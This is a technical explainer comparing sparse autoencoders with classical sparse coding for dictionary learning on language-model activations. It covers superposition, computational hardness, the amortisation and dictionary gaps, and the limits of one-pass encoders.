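# Do sparse autoencoders solve dictionary learning well? Testing them against classical sparse coding

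## Dictionary learning, sparse autoencoders and the question between them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, in the hope of breaking those signals into parts that a person can interpret. It is one method for dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and signal-processing engineers studied long before language models existed. The goal of dictionary learning is to find a set of basic directions such that each vector in a large collection is close to a sum of only a few of them. Older methods run a separate search for each vector to find those few directions. An SAE predicts them in a single step, which takes far less computation but may give worse results.

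### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a list of d numbers, called an activation and written y. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, d is 2,304. The activation encodes whatever the model has computed about the token by that layer. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a user asks about Java, and the activation should differ depending on whether the model treats the word as a programming language or an island.

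A single neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation, often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (roughly, concepts or properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space instead of its own neuron. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as anything more abstract, in a few thousand dimensions at most. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps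 are tolerable, the number that fit grows exponentially with d.

In the best-known demonstration, *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplied the list of features by a matrix, multiplied the result by the transpose of that matrix, added a bias, and applied a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. When all five features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network kept only the most important features, however sparse they were. The same pattern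 appeared in larger toy models, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 features in 20.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to the dot product used to read its neighbour. A negative bias and a ReLU can filter that out. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at 1, their sum points exactly along the feature direction between them, with length 0.62. No method could tell from the activation alone whether it came from those two features or from the one between them. Superposition is workable only because such collisions are rare, which requires that few features be active at once.

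Whether large models use superposition is less certain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The optimisation problem that follows from this hypothesis is well defined whether or not the hypothesis is true, so one can ask how well a method solves the problem before asking what the solution means.

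### The dictionary learning problem

If features are directions and few are active at a time, an activation has the form

y ≈ Dx

where D is a matrix with d rows and m columns. D is the dictionary and its columns are the atoms, one for each feature. The vector x is the sparse code: m coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The set of atoms with non-zero coefficients is the support. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text.

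Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) express this picture as three conditions in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. The number of atoms, m, is much larger than d. The atoms have unit length and are nearly perpendicular, meaning the dictionary's coherence (the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms) is small. Each code has at most k non-zero entries, with k far below m.

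Nobody knows D in advance, so it has to come from data. Put n activations side by side as the columns of a matrix Y, and their codes as the columns of X. The dictionary learning problem, as Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, state it, is then

minimise ‖Y − DX‖² over D and X, subject to ‖dⱼ‖₂ = 1 for every atom and ‖xᵢ‖₀ ≤ k for every code.

The first expression is the sum of the squared errors, and ‖x‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in x. Atoms must have unit length because their scale would otherwise be arbitrary: doubling an atom and halving its coefficients gives the same reconstruction. The limit on non-zero entries matters much more, because without it, infinitely many pairs of D and X fit the data equally well when there are more atoms than dimensions.

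Most methods split the problem into two parts. One part, sparse inference, holds the dictionary fixed and finds the code of each activation. Once the code's support (the set of atoms it uses) is known, ordinary least squares gives the coefficients, so the difficulty is in finding the support. With 4,096 atoms and 20 allowed per code, there are more than 10⁵³ candidate supports. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time, so practical solvers approximate. Some pick atoms greedily, while others replace the count of non-zero entries with the L1 norm ‖x‖₁, the sum of their absolute values, which is far easier to minimise.

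The other step, the dictionary update, improves the atoms while holding the codes, or at least their supports, fixed. It is much easier than sparse coding because the combinatorial choice of which atoms to use is already made. A classical algorithm alternates between the two steps until the error stops falling.

### From image patches to language models

In 1996 Olshausen and Field applied this scheme to photographs of natural scenes in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They wanted to know why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They used patches of 16 by 16 pixels and a dictionary of 192 atoms. For every patch they ran an iterative solver on the coefficients until the objective changed by less than 1%, which took most of the computation. After every 100 patches they updated the atoms with a small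 gradient step to reduce the error. After about 4,000 updates most atoms had become small oriented edges, much like those the cells respond to. Dictionaries have therefore been learned by gradient descent since the field began.

Ten years later, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) presented K-SVD as a generalisation of k-means clustering. K-means alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving the centres, which is dictionary learning with one atom per sample and a coefficient fixed at one. K-SVD allows several atoms per sample. Its update step refits one atom at a time, together with the coefficients of the samples that use it, and its inference step can use any solver.

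Sparse autoencoders are linked to classical sparse coding more directly than the later literature on language models might suggest. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014, first circulated in 2013), Makhzani and Frey argued that both classical steps were too slow for large datasets. Their network multiplies the input by the transpose of a trained dictionary, keeps the k largest results, sets the others to zero and rebuilds the input from the rest. They derived it from an iterative sparse coding algorithm by stopping the search for the support after its first round, and they proved that one round is enough when the atoms overlap little and the active coefficients do not differ too much in size.

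Interpretability researchers took up the idea in 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits the previous year's toy models with setting off the effort to decode superposition by dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried several classical methods before choosing an SAE, which they called a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". They chose it because it scaled easily and because they worried that the classical methods might be too strong, finding features that the model itself cannot use. They trained on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, also started from polysemantic neurons and superposition and arrived at the same method. Within a year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024),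 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had trained an SAE with 16 million atoms on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers:

encoder: x = σ(W(y − b) + c)

decoder: ŷ = Dx + b

W is a matrix with one row per atom, b and c are bias vectors, and ŷ is the rebuilt activation. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In the basic version σ is a ReLU, and training adjusts W, D, b and c by gradient descent to reduce

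‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖x‖₁

averaged over the data, where λ sets the price of using more or larger coefficients.

Each SAE training step does some sparse inference and some dictionary updating, the two halves of dictionary learning. The encoder infers the sparse code x, and a gradient step updates the dictionary D. The gradient of the squared error with respect to D is 2(ŷ − y)xᵀ, the same quantity that drives the atoms in Olshausen and Field's method, and it has this form however x was computed. In an SAE, the gradient also flows back through x into the encoder weights W, so the encoder gradually gets better at predicting codes that reconstruct the activations. Statisticians call this amortised inference. The work of solving for codes goes into training one predictor, which then needs a matrix multiplication for each new activation.

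The common variants differ mainly in σ and in the loss. A ReLU with an L1 penalty sets some coefficients to zero and shrinks the rest. For one atom whose true coefficient is a, the minimum of (a − x)² + λx is at x = a − λ/2, which is always too small. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted from Makhzani and Frey, keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the others, so it fixes k directly and needs no penalty. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each atom, zeroes entries below it and leaves those above it unchanged. Its loss penalizes the number of non-zero entries instead of their size.

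*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents Matryoshka SAEs, which change the loss. They nest several dictionaries inside one another. The first atoms must rebuild the activation alone, then a longer list that includes them must do so, and so on up to the full dictionary, and the loss adds up the errors. This is meant to stop general atoms from developing holes. In an ordinary SAE, an atom for female names can turn into one for all female names except Lily once a Lily atom exists, because using the Lily atom alone, when both atoms apply, saves a non-zero entry. The nesting does not depend on the encoder, and Valentin and colleagues later applied it to K-SVD.

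### The restricted half

The SAE decoder is a linear sum of atoms, as in the classical methods, so an SAE could represent any dictionary that K-SVD could find. The bias b only shifts the origin. An SAE is more restricted than the classical methods only in the codes it can produce.

Finding the best support means comparing combinations of atoms, because whether an atom is worth including depends on which others are already in. An SAE's encoder instead scores each atom with one dot product and a constant. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, whether an atom is included does not depend on the other atoms' scores, and TopK only ranks the scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey, reports a theoretical result about layer width. To recover every combination of active features, a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features,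 while a width proportional to that number is enough for sparse optimisation. An SAE's encoder is not purely linear, so the result does not carry over directly, but it gives a reason to expect some loss from scoring atoms this way.

Another, smaller restriction is that the usual encoders produce only non-negative coefficients, whereas the classical problem allows negative ones. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that trained dictionaries therefore often contain both an atom and its near opposite, which wastes capacity. A simple fix is to select the k entries with the largest absolute values. They list the limited power of a near-linear encoder as a separate problem.

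For any given dictionary, then, the encoder's codes can at best match the best codes with the same number of non-zero entries. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) call the shortfall the amortisation gap. They tested inference and dictionary learning separately, which made the gap measurable.

The encoder's mistakes may also make the dictionary worse, which is harder to see. The gradient used to update the atoms contains x, so if the encoder regularly activates the wrong atoms, training updates the wrong atoms. The dictionary could then settle into one that suits the encoder but is worse than the best available. Or the mistakes might average out over millions of activations, and training would still learn the right atoms. The formulas alone don't show which happens.

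The first question is whether the encoder chooses poor codes when the dictionary is held fixed. The second is whether training with such an encoder produces a poor dictionary. The answers may differ. If only the codes are poor, an iterative solver can replace the encoder in a trained SAE, but a poor dictionary has to be learned again.

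## What near-optimal means and how to measure a gap

Nobody knows how good the best solution is for real activations, so researchers can't measure how far an SAE falls short of it. They can only compare the SAE with other methods, which can prove that a gap exists but can't rule one out.

### Why nobody can certify the optimum

Both sparse inference and dictionary learning as a whole are computationally hard. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) starts from the problem of finding, for a fixed allowed error, the code with the fewest non-zero entries. This problem is NP-hard, and unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a code within any constant factor of the smallest count. Tillmann proves the same for the joint problem of finding the dictionary that gives the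 sparsest exact codes, even when the dictionary has only as many atoms as the data has dimensions.

The problem in the previous section is slightly different, because it fixes k and minimises the error. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, prove that this version is also NP-hard, even with two atoms and one atom per code. Sparse inference is trivial in that case, since one can try both atoms and keep the better one. But there are 2ⁿ ways to divide n activations between two atoms, and the best atoms depend on the division. An efficient algorithm would also solve the densest cut problem, a hard problem about splitting a graph in two. Accepting an error within some small ε of the optimum doesn't make the problem tractable if the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε.

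Razaviyayn and colleagues add that sparse inference alone is not NP-hard for a fixed k, since one can try every support and the number of supports grows only as a power of m. But with 20 atoms out of 4,096, there are still far too many supports to try.

All of this concerns the worst case. Activations may be much easier than inputs built to be hard, and a solver may well find the best codes for them. But confirming that it has requires a lower bound, meaning an error that provably no solution can beat.

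Such bounds exist for a single code and a fixed dictionary. Branch-and-bound algorithms split the possible supports into groups according to which atoms they include or exclude, compute a lower bound on the objective for each group, and discard any group whose bound is higher than the objective value of the best code found so far. The standard way to compute these bounds, described in *A Generic Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for ℓ₀-Penalized Problems* (2025), is to replace the ℓ₀ penalty with the tightest convex function that lies below it. As *Compressed Sensing* (2023) explains, the smallest bound among the remaining groups holds for the whole problem, so once it is close to the objective value of the best code found, that code is provably near-optimal.

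Branch-and-bound stops being practical at about the sparsity levels where SAEs operate, and it is far too slow to certify millions of activations. In the least-squares tests in *Box-constrained L0 Bregman-relaxations* (2025), it certified the best solution every time when the true code had 10 non-zero entries. With 25, it failed to finish in 30 minutes, and approximate solvers found better solutions in three or four seconds.

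When the dictionary is also unknown, the only lower bound usable in practice is zero. The obvious relaxation, dropping the limit on k, gives zero because a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can then reconstruct every activation exactly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) turns a closely related problem, with an L1 penalty and non-negative codes, into a convex one, where any local optimum is global. But this needs at least n(n + 1)/2 atoms, where n is the number of activations. For a million activations that is about 500 billion atoms, and even then it is NP-hard to check whether a candidate satisfies the constraints.

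Dorrell also derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. For example, no atom may be active only when some other atom is active. Real SAEs meet these conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them on more distant data. A violation proves that the dictionary is not optimal for that data, but meeting the conditions doesn't prove that it is optimal, because a poor local optimum also meets them.

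### Splitting the excess error

Let E(SAE) be the error of a trained SAE, E(D) the lowest error that any codes with k non-zero entries could reach using the SAE's dictionary D, and E(best) the lowest error with any dictionary of the same size. Then

E(SAE) − E(best) = [E(SAE) − E(D)] + [E(D) − E(best)].

The first bracket is the amortisation gap and the second is the dictionary gap. Neither can be negative. Of the three errors, only E(SAE) can be measured directly. Running a solver on the SAE's dictionary gives an upper bound on E(D), and training another dictionary gives an upper bound on E(best).

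Here is an example with invented numbers. An SAE's error is 0.30 of the variance in the activations. A pursuit solver, which picks atoms greedily, gets 0.24 with the same dictionary and the same k. The solver's error falls to 0.22 when it uses a dictionary of the same size learned by a classical algorithm.

The amortisation gap is at least 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06. The best codes for the SAE's dictionary are at least as good as the solver's, so a better solver could only widen the gap. By the same reasoning the total excess error is at least 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08. It is tempting to conclude that the dictionary gap is at least 0.02, but that doesn't follow. The 0.02 is a difference between two numbers that may both be too high, by unknown amounts. All three rows below fit the same measurements:

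| What might be true | E(D) | E(best) | Amortisation gap | Dictionary gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both searches found the optimum | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| The solver missed better codes | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Retraining missed a better dictionary | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

In the second row the SAE's dictionary is perfect, and in the third the dictionary accounts for more than half of the excess. Measuring the dictionary gap precisely would require a solver known to be close to optimal on the SAE's dictionary and some reason to think the retrained dictionary is close to the best.

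The hypothetical solver cuts the error by 20%, which is realistic because *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports cuts of 15 to 25% from replacing the encoder with a greedy solver.

The bounds hold only if every method uses the same k and the same number of atoms. If the solver may use negative coefficients and the encoder may not, part of the 0.06 comes from the negative coefficients rather than from better inference. The methods must also be tested on activations that none of them was trained on. Tillmann notes that with as many atoms as training samples, a dictionary could consist of the samples themselves and reconstruct each one with a single atom.

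If the classical dictionary had done no better than the SAE's, Valentin and colleagues would take that to suggest that SAEs find strong solutions, since two very different algorithms would otherwise have to fall short by the same amount. This is reasonable, but the two could share a weakness, such as crude inference during training, and a tie would not bound how far either one is from optimal.

### Low error and the right atoms

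A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the directions that generated them. Limiting k narrows the set of dictionaries that fit well, but how much depends on the data. If the data is noisy, the true dictionary may not even have the lowest training error, because another dictionary can fit some of the noise.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions about recovery. The first is whether an activation's true code is the only one that fits when the dictionary is known. The second is whether the activations determine the dictionary.

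For a known dictionary, the classical answer uses its coherence, written μ. If an activation is an exact sum of k atoms and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then its sparse code is unique, and both L1 minimisation and a standard greedy solver will find it. The pentagon from the toy models shows the condition at work. Two non-neighbouring directions there are 144 degrees apart, so μ is 0.81 and k has to be below 1.12. The guarantee covers one active feature, and two active features can indeed collide with a third.

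More atoms in the same space means more overlap. The Welch bound gives the least coherence that m unit vectors in d dimensions can have:

μ ≥ √[(m − d) / (d(m − 1))].

For Gemma-2-2B, with d = 2,304, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has a coherence of at least 0.0138, so the condition guarantees recovery up to k = 36 at best. With 16,384 atoms, the minimum coherence is 0.0193 and the limit falls to k = 26. As m grows further, the minimum coherence, given by the Welch bound, approaches 1/√d = 1/48, and the limit falls to k = 24. These limits assume dictionaries that reach the minimum coherence, but learned dictionaries are far more coherent. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.5 lowers the guaranteed k to 1.

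That collapse is a reason not to rely too heavily on the condition, which is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the worst pair of atoms, which most codes don't use. A dictionary that fails the condition may still allow recovery of nearly every code.

The restricted isometry property is a finer criterion, which requires Dx to have nearly the same length as x for every sufficiently sparse x. If this holds for codes with 2k non-zero entries, no two different codes with k non-zero entries can produce the same activation, because their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and D cannot map it to zero. Random dictionaries have the property with high probability once d exceeds some constant times k ln(m/k). The allowed k then grows almost in proportion to d, compared with only √d under the coherence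 condition.

In tests on synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues saw recovery switch from failure to success at about d = 2k ln(m/k). If that carried over to d = 2,304, recovery would work up to about k = 600 with 4,096 atoms and k = 280 with 16,384, more than ten times the k that coherence guarantees. We shouldn't expect a learned dictionary to behave like a random one, and real activations are not exact sums of k atoms. Still, the difference shows that failing a coherence test is only weak evidence that recovery will fail.

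### How much data a dictionary needs

Recovering an unknown dictionary also takes enough samples. In *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015) derive a limit on accuracy that applies to every algorithm, however much computation it uses. They treat learning as a communication problem in which a receiver must work out which of many similar dictionaries generated the noisy samples. If the samples carry too little information to tell these dictionaries apart, no algorithm can estimate the dictionary accurately.

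Their result for sparse codes assumes that every set of k atoms is equally likely, that active coefficients are independent with equal variance, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the true dictionary roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. Write SNR for the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. Once n is large, the squared error of the estimate, summed over all atoms, is in the worst case at least about

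m² / (1600 · SNR · n).

To reach a given total error, the number of samples therefore has to grow with the square of m and in inverse proportion to the SNR. With an SNR of 1 and a total squared error of 1, the minimum is about 10,500 samples for 4,096 atoms and 168,000 for 16,384. The growth is quadratic because the error is summed over the whole dictionary. If the allowed error per atom is fixed instead, the minimum grows only in proportion to m, because the total allowed error also grows with m.

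Language-model dictionaries train on millions or billions of activations, so this limit does not rule them out, but it doesn't show that they have enough data either. The guarantee that Jung and colleagues cite for noisy data and more atoms than dimensions requires on the order of m³d samples, or about 10¹⁴ for 4,096 atoms in Gemma-2-2B. For extremely sparse codes, other algorithms succeed with roughly m² samples, so the limit is close to tight in that case.

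The assumption that all atoms are equally common probably matters more than the constants. An atom that never appears in the data cannot be learned, and for every atom to appear at least once, n has to grow with (1/θ) log m, where θ is the chance that a given atom is active. If some features of text occur once in ten million tokens, those features determine how large n must be.

### Where training can get stuck

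Gradient descent may not find the right answer even when data is ample and that answer is unique. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for SAEs and several related methods. The analysis assumes that activations are exact sums of unit-length feature directions, weighted by independent, non-negative coefficients, and it leaves out the biases.

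They also assume extreme sparsity. With F features, each active with probability p, they require Fp ≤ 1, so an activation contains at most one active feature on average. Activations with several features are then rare, and the loss is approximately a weighted sum of the SAE's errors in reconstructing each feature when it appears alone. The approximation is off by at most C(Fp)², where C is the largest possible squared error. At Fp = 1 this bound is C, which rules nothing out, so the theory is useful only when Fp is well below 1, far from the setting of an SAE with k = 20.

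In this setting, if we fix which features switch on which atoms, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder, but not in both at once. This is why the loss is called "piecewise biconvex". An encoder and decoder can each be optimal given the other and still be a bad solution overall.

Their worked example has two equally weighted features at right angles and an SAE with two atoms, only one of which may be active at a time. The first atom responds to both features and points halfway between them, at (½, ½). The second never activates. The SAE therefore reconstructs each feature as (½, ½), for a squared error of ½ each and 1 in total, although a solution with zero error exists. The gradient is zero because no setting of a single atom gets the total error below 1, and the second atom receives no gradient because it never activates.

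Tang and colleagues state a general theorem that every assignment of features to atoms that an encoder can produce has a stuck point of this kind, provided at least one atom serves two or more features. Their proof is flawed. They choose the best decoder for a given encoder and then assume that the encoder's gradient is also zero, but only its component along the encoder's weights has to be. The theorem fails in their example if the second feature has four times the weight of the first. The best atom then shifts towards the heavier feature, the best encoder for that atom shifts the same way, and this continues until the atom represents only the heavier feature. Training still loses one feature and leaves one atom dead, but no atom is shared.

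Dead atoms can still trap training at a poor solution. How often this happens in practice is a separate question, and the paper gives no guarantee about where gradient descent ends up. It also attributes feature absorption, as in the atom for female names that excludes Lily, to points where training gets stuck. Dorrell instead derives absorption from the objective itself. If that is right, absorption would appear even at the optimum, and better optimisation would not remove it.

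As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which requires knowing some meaningful directions in advance and adds a penalty that pulls some encoder rows and atoms towards them. They tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and 16,000 atoms, using 100 true features as anchors. Among the other 900, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9% without anchoring and 87.6% with it, while a ReLU SAE recovered none either way. The score compares true features with encoder rows, not with atoms. Each activation contained ten active features on average, which is well outside the regime of the theory. Changing k had a larger effect than anchoring. Without anchoring, the TopK SAE recovered every feature with k = 32 and 86.7% with k = 128.

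The simpler remedy is to revive an SAE's dead atoms by pointing them toward the inputs it reconstructs worst, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 atoms on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps. The run that revived dead atoms after step 5,000 ended with a lower loss than the ordinary run, so the ordinary run had not reached the lowest loss possible with that architecture.

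## What a one-pass linear encoder can and cannot compute

When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, no encoder of the usual SAE form can recover every sparse code exactly, even where a slower method can. O'Neill and colleagues prove this and conclude that an SAE must have a non-zero amortisation gap. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, which they measured separately on synthetic data and on GPT-2 activations. Several other theorems describe when a single pass comes close.

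### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes conditions that favor the encoder, except that m is larger than d. Activations are exact, noiseless sums of at most k atoms, with k at least 2, and the encoder's weights can be chosen with full knowledge of the dictionary. The dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property and d is at least about k log(m/k), so an iterative solver could recover the codes.

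We ignore biases for now, so an activation y = Dx produces the scores WDx, one for each atom. In the m-by-m matrix G = WD, the entry Gᵢⱼ is the amount that atom j, when active with coefficient 1, adds to the score of atom i. Suppose the encoder, which applies a ReLU to the scores, returns the right code every time.

1. When atom i is active alone with coefficient 1, its score has to be 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1.
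2. When atoms i and j are both active with coefficient 1, the score of atom i is Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ. It still has to be 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
3. The same goes for every pair of atoms, so G is the identity matrix, which has rank m.
4. But G is the product of W and D, and everything passes through an activation with only d coordinates. The rank of G is therefore at most d, which is less than m. This is a contradiction.

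O'Neill and colleagues let the single-atom codes have any non-zero size. The matrix of scores is then diagonal and still has rank m, so the same contradiction follows.

The obstacle disappears if the atoms are linearly independent, which requires no more atoms than dimensions. Each row of W can then be perpendicular to every atom except its own. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives the example of the features "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A readout vector perpendicular to the "happy" direction still measures "cat" perfectly. This is one reason an SAE's encoder weights can differ from its atoms.

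O'Neill and colleagues prove the theorem without biases and state that it extends to encoders that have them. They are right, and it also extends to thresholds, if coefficients can vary in size. When atoms i and j are both active, the score of atom i is Gᵢᵢxᵢ + Gᵢⱼxⱼ + cᵢ, where cᵢ is the bias. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all leave the scores they keep unchanged, so this sum must equal xᵢ whatever the two coefficients are. Therefore Gᵢᵢ = 1, Gᵢⱼ = 0 and cᵢ = 0, so G is again the identity.

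The theorem is about codes, whereas the amortisation gap defined earlier is about reconstruction error. In this setting, failing to find the true code implies a reconstruction error, because no other code that sparse reconstructs the input exactly.

### Three atoms in a plane

Three unit atoms in the plane at 120 degrees to one another (d = 2, m = 3) have pairwise inner products of −0.5. If codes must be non-negative with at most two non-zero entries, the right code is easy to find. The atoms divide the plane into three sectors, and each point is a unique non-negative combination of the two atoms on either side of it.

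Now let the encoder be the transposed dictionary followed by a ReLU.

| Input | True code | Scores | Encoder's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| d₁ + d₂ | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| d₁ + 0.2d₂ | (1, 0.2, 0) | (0.9, −0.3, −0.6) | (0.9, 0, 0) |

The first code is exact. In the second, the encoder picks the right atoms but halves both coefficients, because each atom lowers the other's score by 0.5. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this but make the first code wrong. The mistake is mild, since least squares on the two chosen atoms would recover the true coefficients.

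The third is worse because the encoder misses an active atom. The score of atom 2 is x₂ − x₁/2, so the ReLU sets it to zero whenever atom 2's coefficient is at most half of atom 1's. Least squares can't fix this because it only adjusts the coefficients of atoms already in the support.

No other choice of weights and biases would get every support right. Atom 1 is active in the two sectors next to it, which together span 240 degrees. But a single score is above its threshold only on one side of a straight line, and no straight line separates a 240-degree wedge from the rest of the plane.

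TopK does better here because, with k = 2, it keeps the two highest scores, and for any code with two active atoms, those scores belong to the active atoms. On the third input it keeps 0.9 and −0.3, so the support is correct and only the coefficients are wrong. An SAE has no least-squares step to correct them, but one could be added.

A second pass also finds the missing atom. Subtracting the first reconstruction, 0.9d₁, from the third input leaves 0.1d₁ + 0.2d₂, which has scores (0, 0.15, −0.15). Adding these to the first code and applying the ReLU gives (0.9, 0.15, 0), and further rounds converge to (1, 0.2, 0). The first pass missed atom 2 because atom 1 made its score negative, and subtracting most of atom 1 made the score positive. The rank argument doesn't apply to this procedure, because the second pass works on a remainder that depends non-linearly on the input.

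Nelson and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Gregor and LeCun's 2010 work. Even with a known dictionary and a solver's codes as training targets, learning a good map from inputs to codes required a specialised recurrent network, which refines its estimate over several steps.

### When one pass finds the right atoms

The theorem rules out an encoder that is exact on every possible code, but an encoder could still be nearly exact on nearly all the codes that occur. Mencattini and colleagues note that the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. The theorem concerns only expressiveness, and it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

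Two earlier papers prove that autoencoders can do sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these results are consistent with theirs because the assumptions differ. The earlier theorems assume an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary and codes drawn at random, and they guarantee success only with high probability. They also mostly concern the support, and the three-atom example shows that an encoder can get the support right and the coefficients wrong.

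Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders*, study a ReLU encoder with non-negative codes whose active coefficients lie between a and b, with mean x̄. Each row of the encoder is within a distance δ of its true atom, and the dictionary has coherence μ. An active atom can then add at most δ + μ, times its coefficient, to the score of an inactive one. With k active atoms, the expected interference is at most kx̄(δ + μ). They set the bias to subtract twice that amount. Interference would have to reach double its maximum expected size to switch on an inactive atom, and for any one atom the probability of this is at most

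exp(−2kx̄² / (b − a)²).

The active atoms, however, have to survive the same subtraction, as well as any negative interference. The proof guarantees this if

a ≥ (b + 2x̄) k (δ + μ) / (1 − δ).

This condition is strict. If the encoder matches the atoms exactly (δ = 0) and coherence is 0.0138, the lowest possible for 4,096 atoms in Gemma-2-2B, the condition allows 24 active atoms when all active coefficients are equal. It allows three when the coefficients are spread evenly between 1 and 10, as in the simulations that Rangamani and colleagues ran. Those simulations used 100 dimensions, up to 4,096 atoms and codes with about two active atoms at most. They also set the bias to only 15% of its size in the theorem so that the ReLU would recover a large part of the support.

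Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, analyze training. They also assume a starting point near the true dictionary. For non-negative codes and a ReLU, their result limits k to the order of 1/δ², which they call rather restrictive. The bias has to be negative to keep out interference while the encoder is inaccurate, but it also lowers every active coefficient by the same amount, which distorts the gradient. They could not prove both correct supports and convergence for any constant bias, so they shrink the bias at each step as the encoder improves.

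A hard threshold avoids the conflict because it filters out inactive atoms without changing the coefficients of active ones. Their analysis covers both support recovery and training when the threshold is half the smallest coefficient and the bias is zero. This is a theoretical argument for JumpReLU over a ReLU with a negative bias. But the threshold does not remove interference between active atoms, so it would leave the 0.9 and the two values of 0.5 in the table unchanged.

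Nguyen and colleagues prove that, given the right supports and unlimited data, gradient descent moves steadily towards the true dictionary until it is within a small distance of it. Their experiment shows how much the starting point matters. They used ten atoms in 784 dimensions with one active atom per sample, which is about the easiest case there is. Training from random weights or from the data's principal components did not recover the atoms, though it reached a low reconstruction loss when there was little noise.

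Better handling of the biases may reduce the need for a good starting point. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents an SAE training method that adapts the biases as it runs, and proves that the method recovers all the features under a particular statistical model of the data. This result is about learning the dictionary. It doesn't contradict O'Neill and colleagues' theorem, because an encoder can lead training to the right atoms without returning exact codes.

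Signal-processing researchers have analysed one-pass inference for longer, under the name thresholding. In *Why Gabor Frames?*, Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010) study a method that takes the inner product of the signal with each atom, keeps the atoms whose inner product exceeds a threshold in absolute value, and finds their coefficients by least squares. Without the least-squares step, this is a JumpReLU encoder with W equal to the transposed dictionary, extended to allow negative coefficients.

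Earlier guarantees for thresholding held only for k up to the order of 1/μ, which is at most about √d. Bajwa and colleagues add a second measure, average coherence, which is the largest absolute value, across all atoms, of an atom's average signed inner product with the others. It is small when positive and negative overlaps cancel. If both measures are small enough, thresholding recovers most supports with k up to the order of d/log d. Ignoring constants, this raises the limit for d = 2,304 from 48 to about 300.

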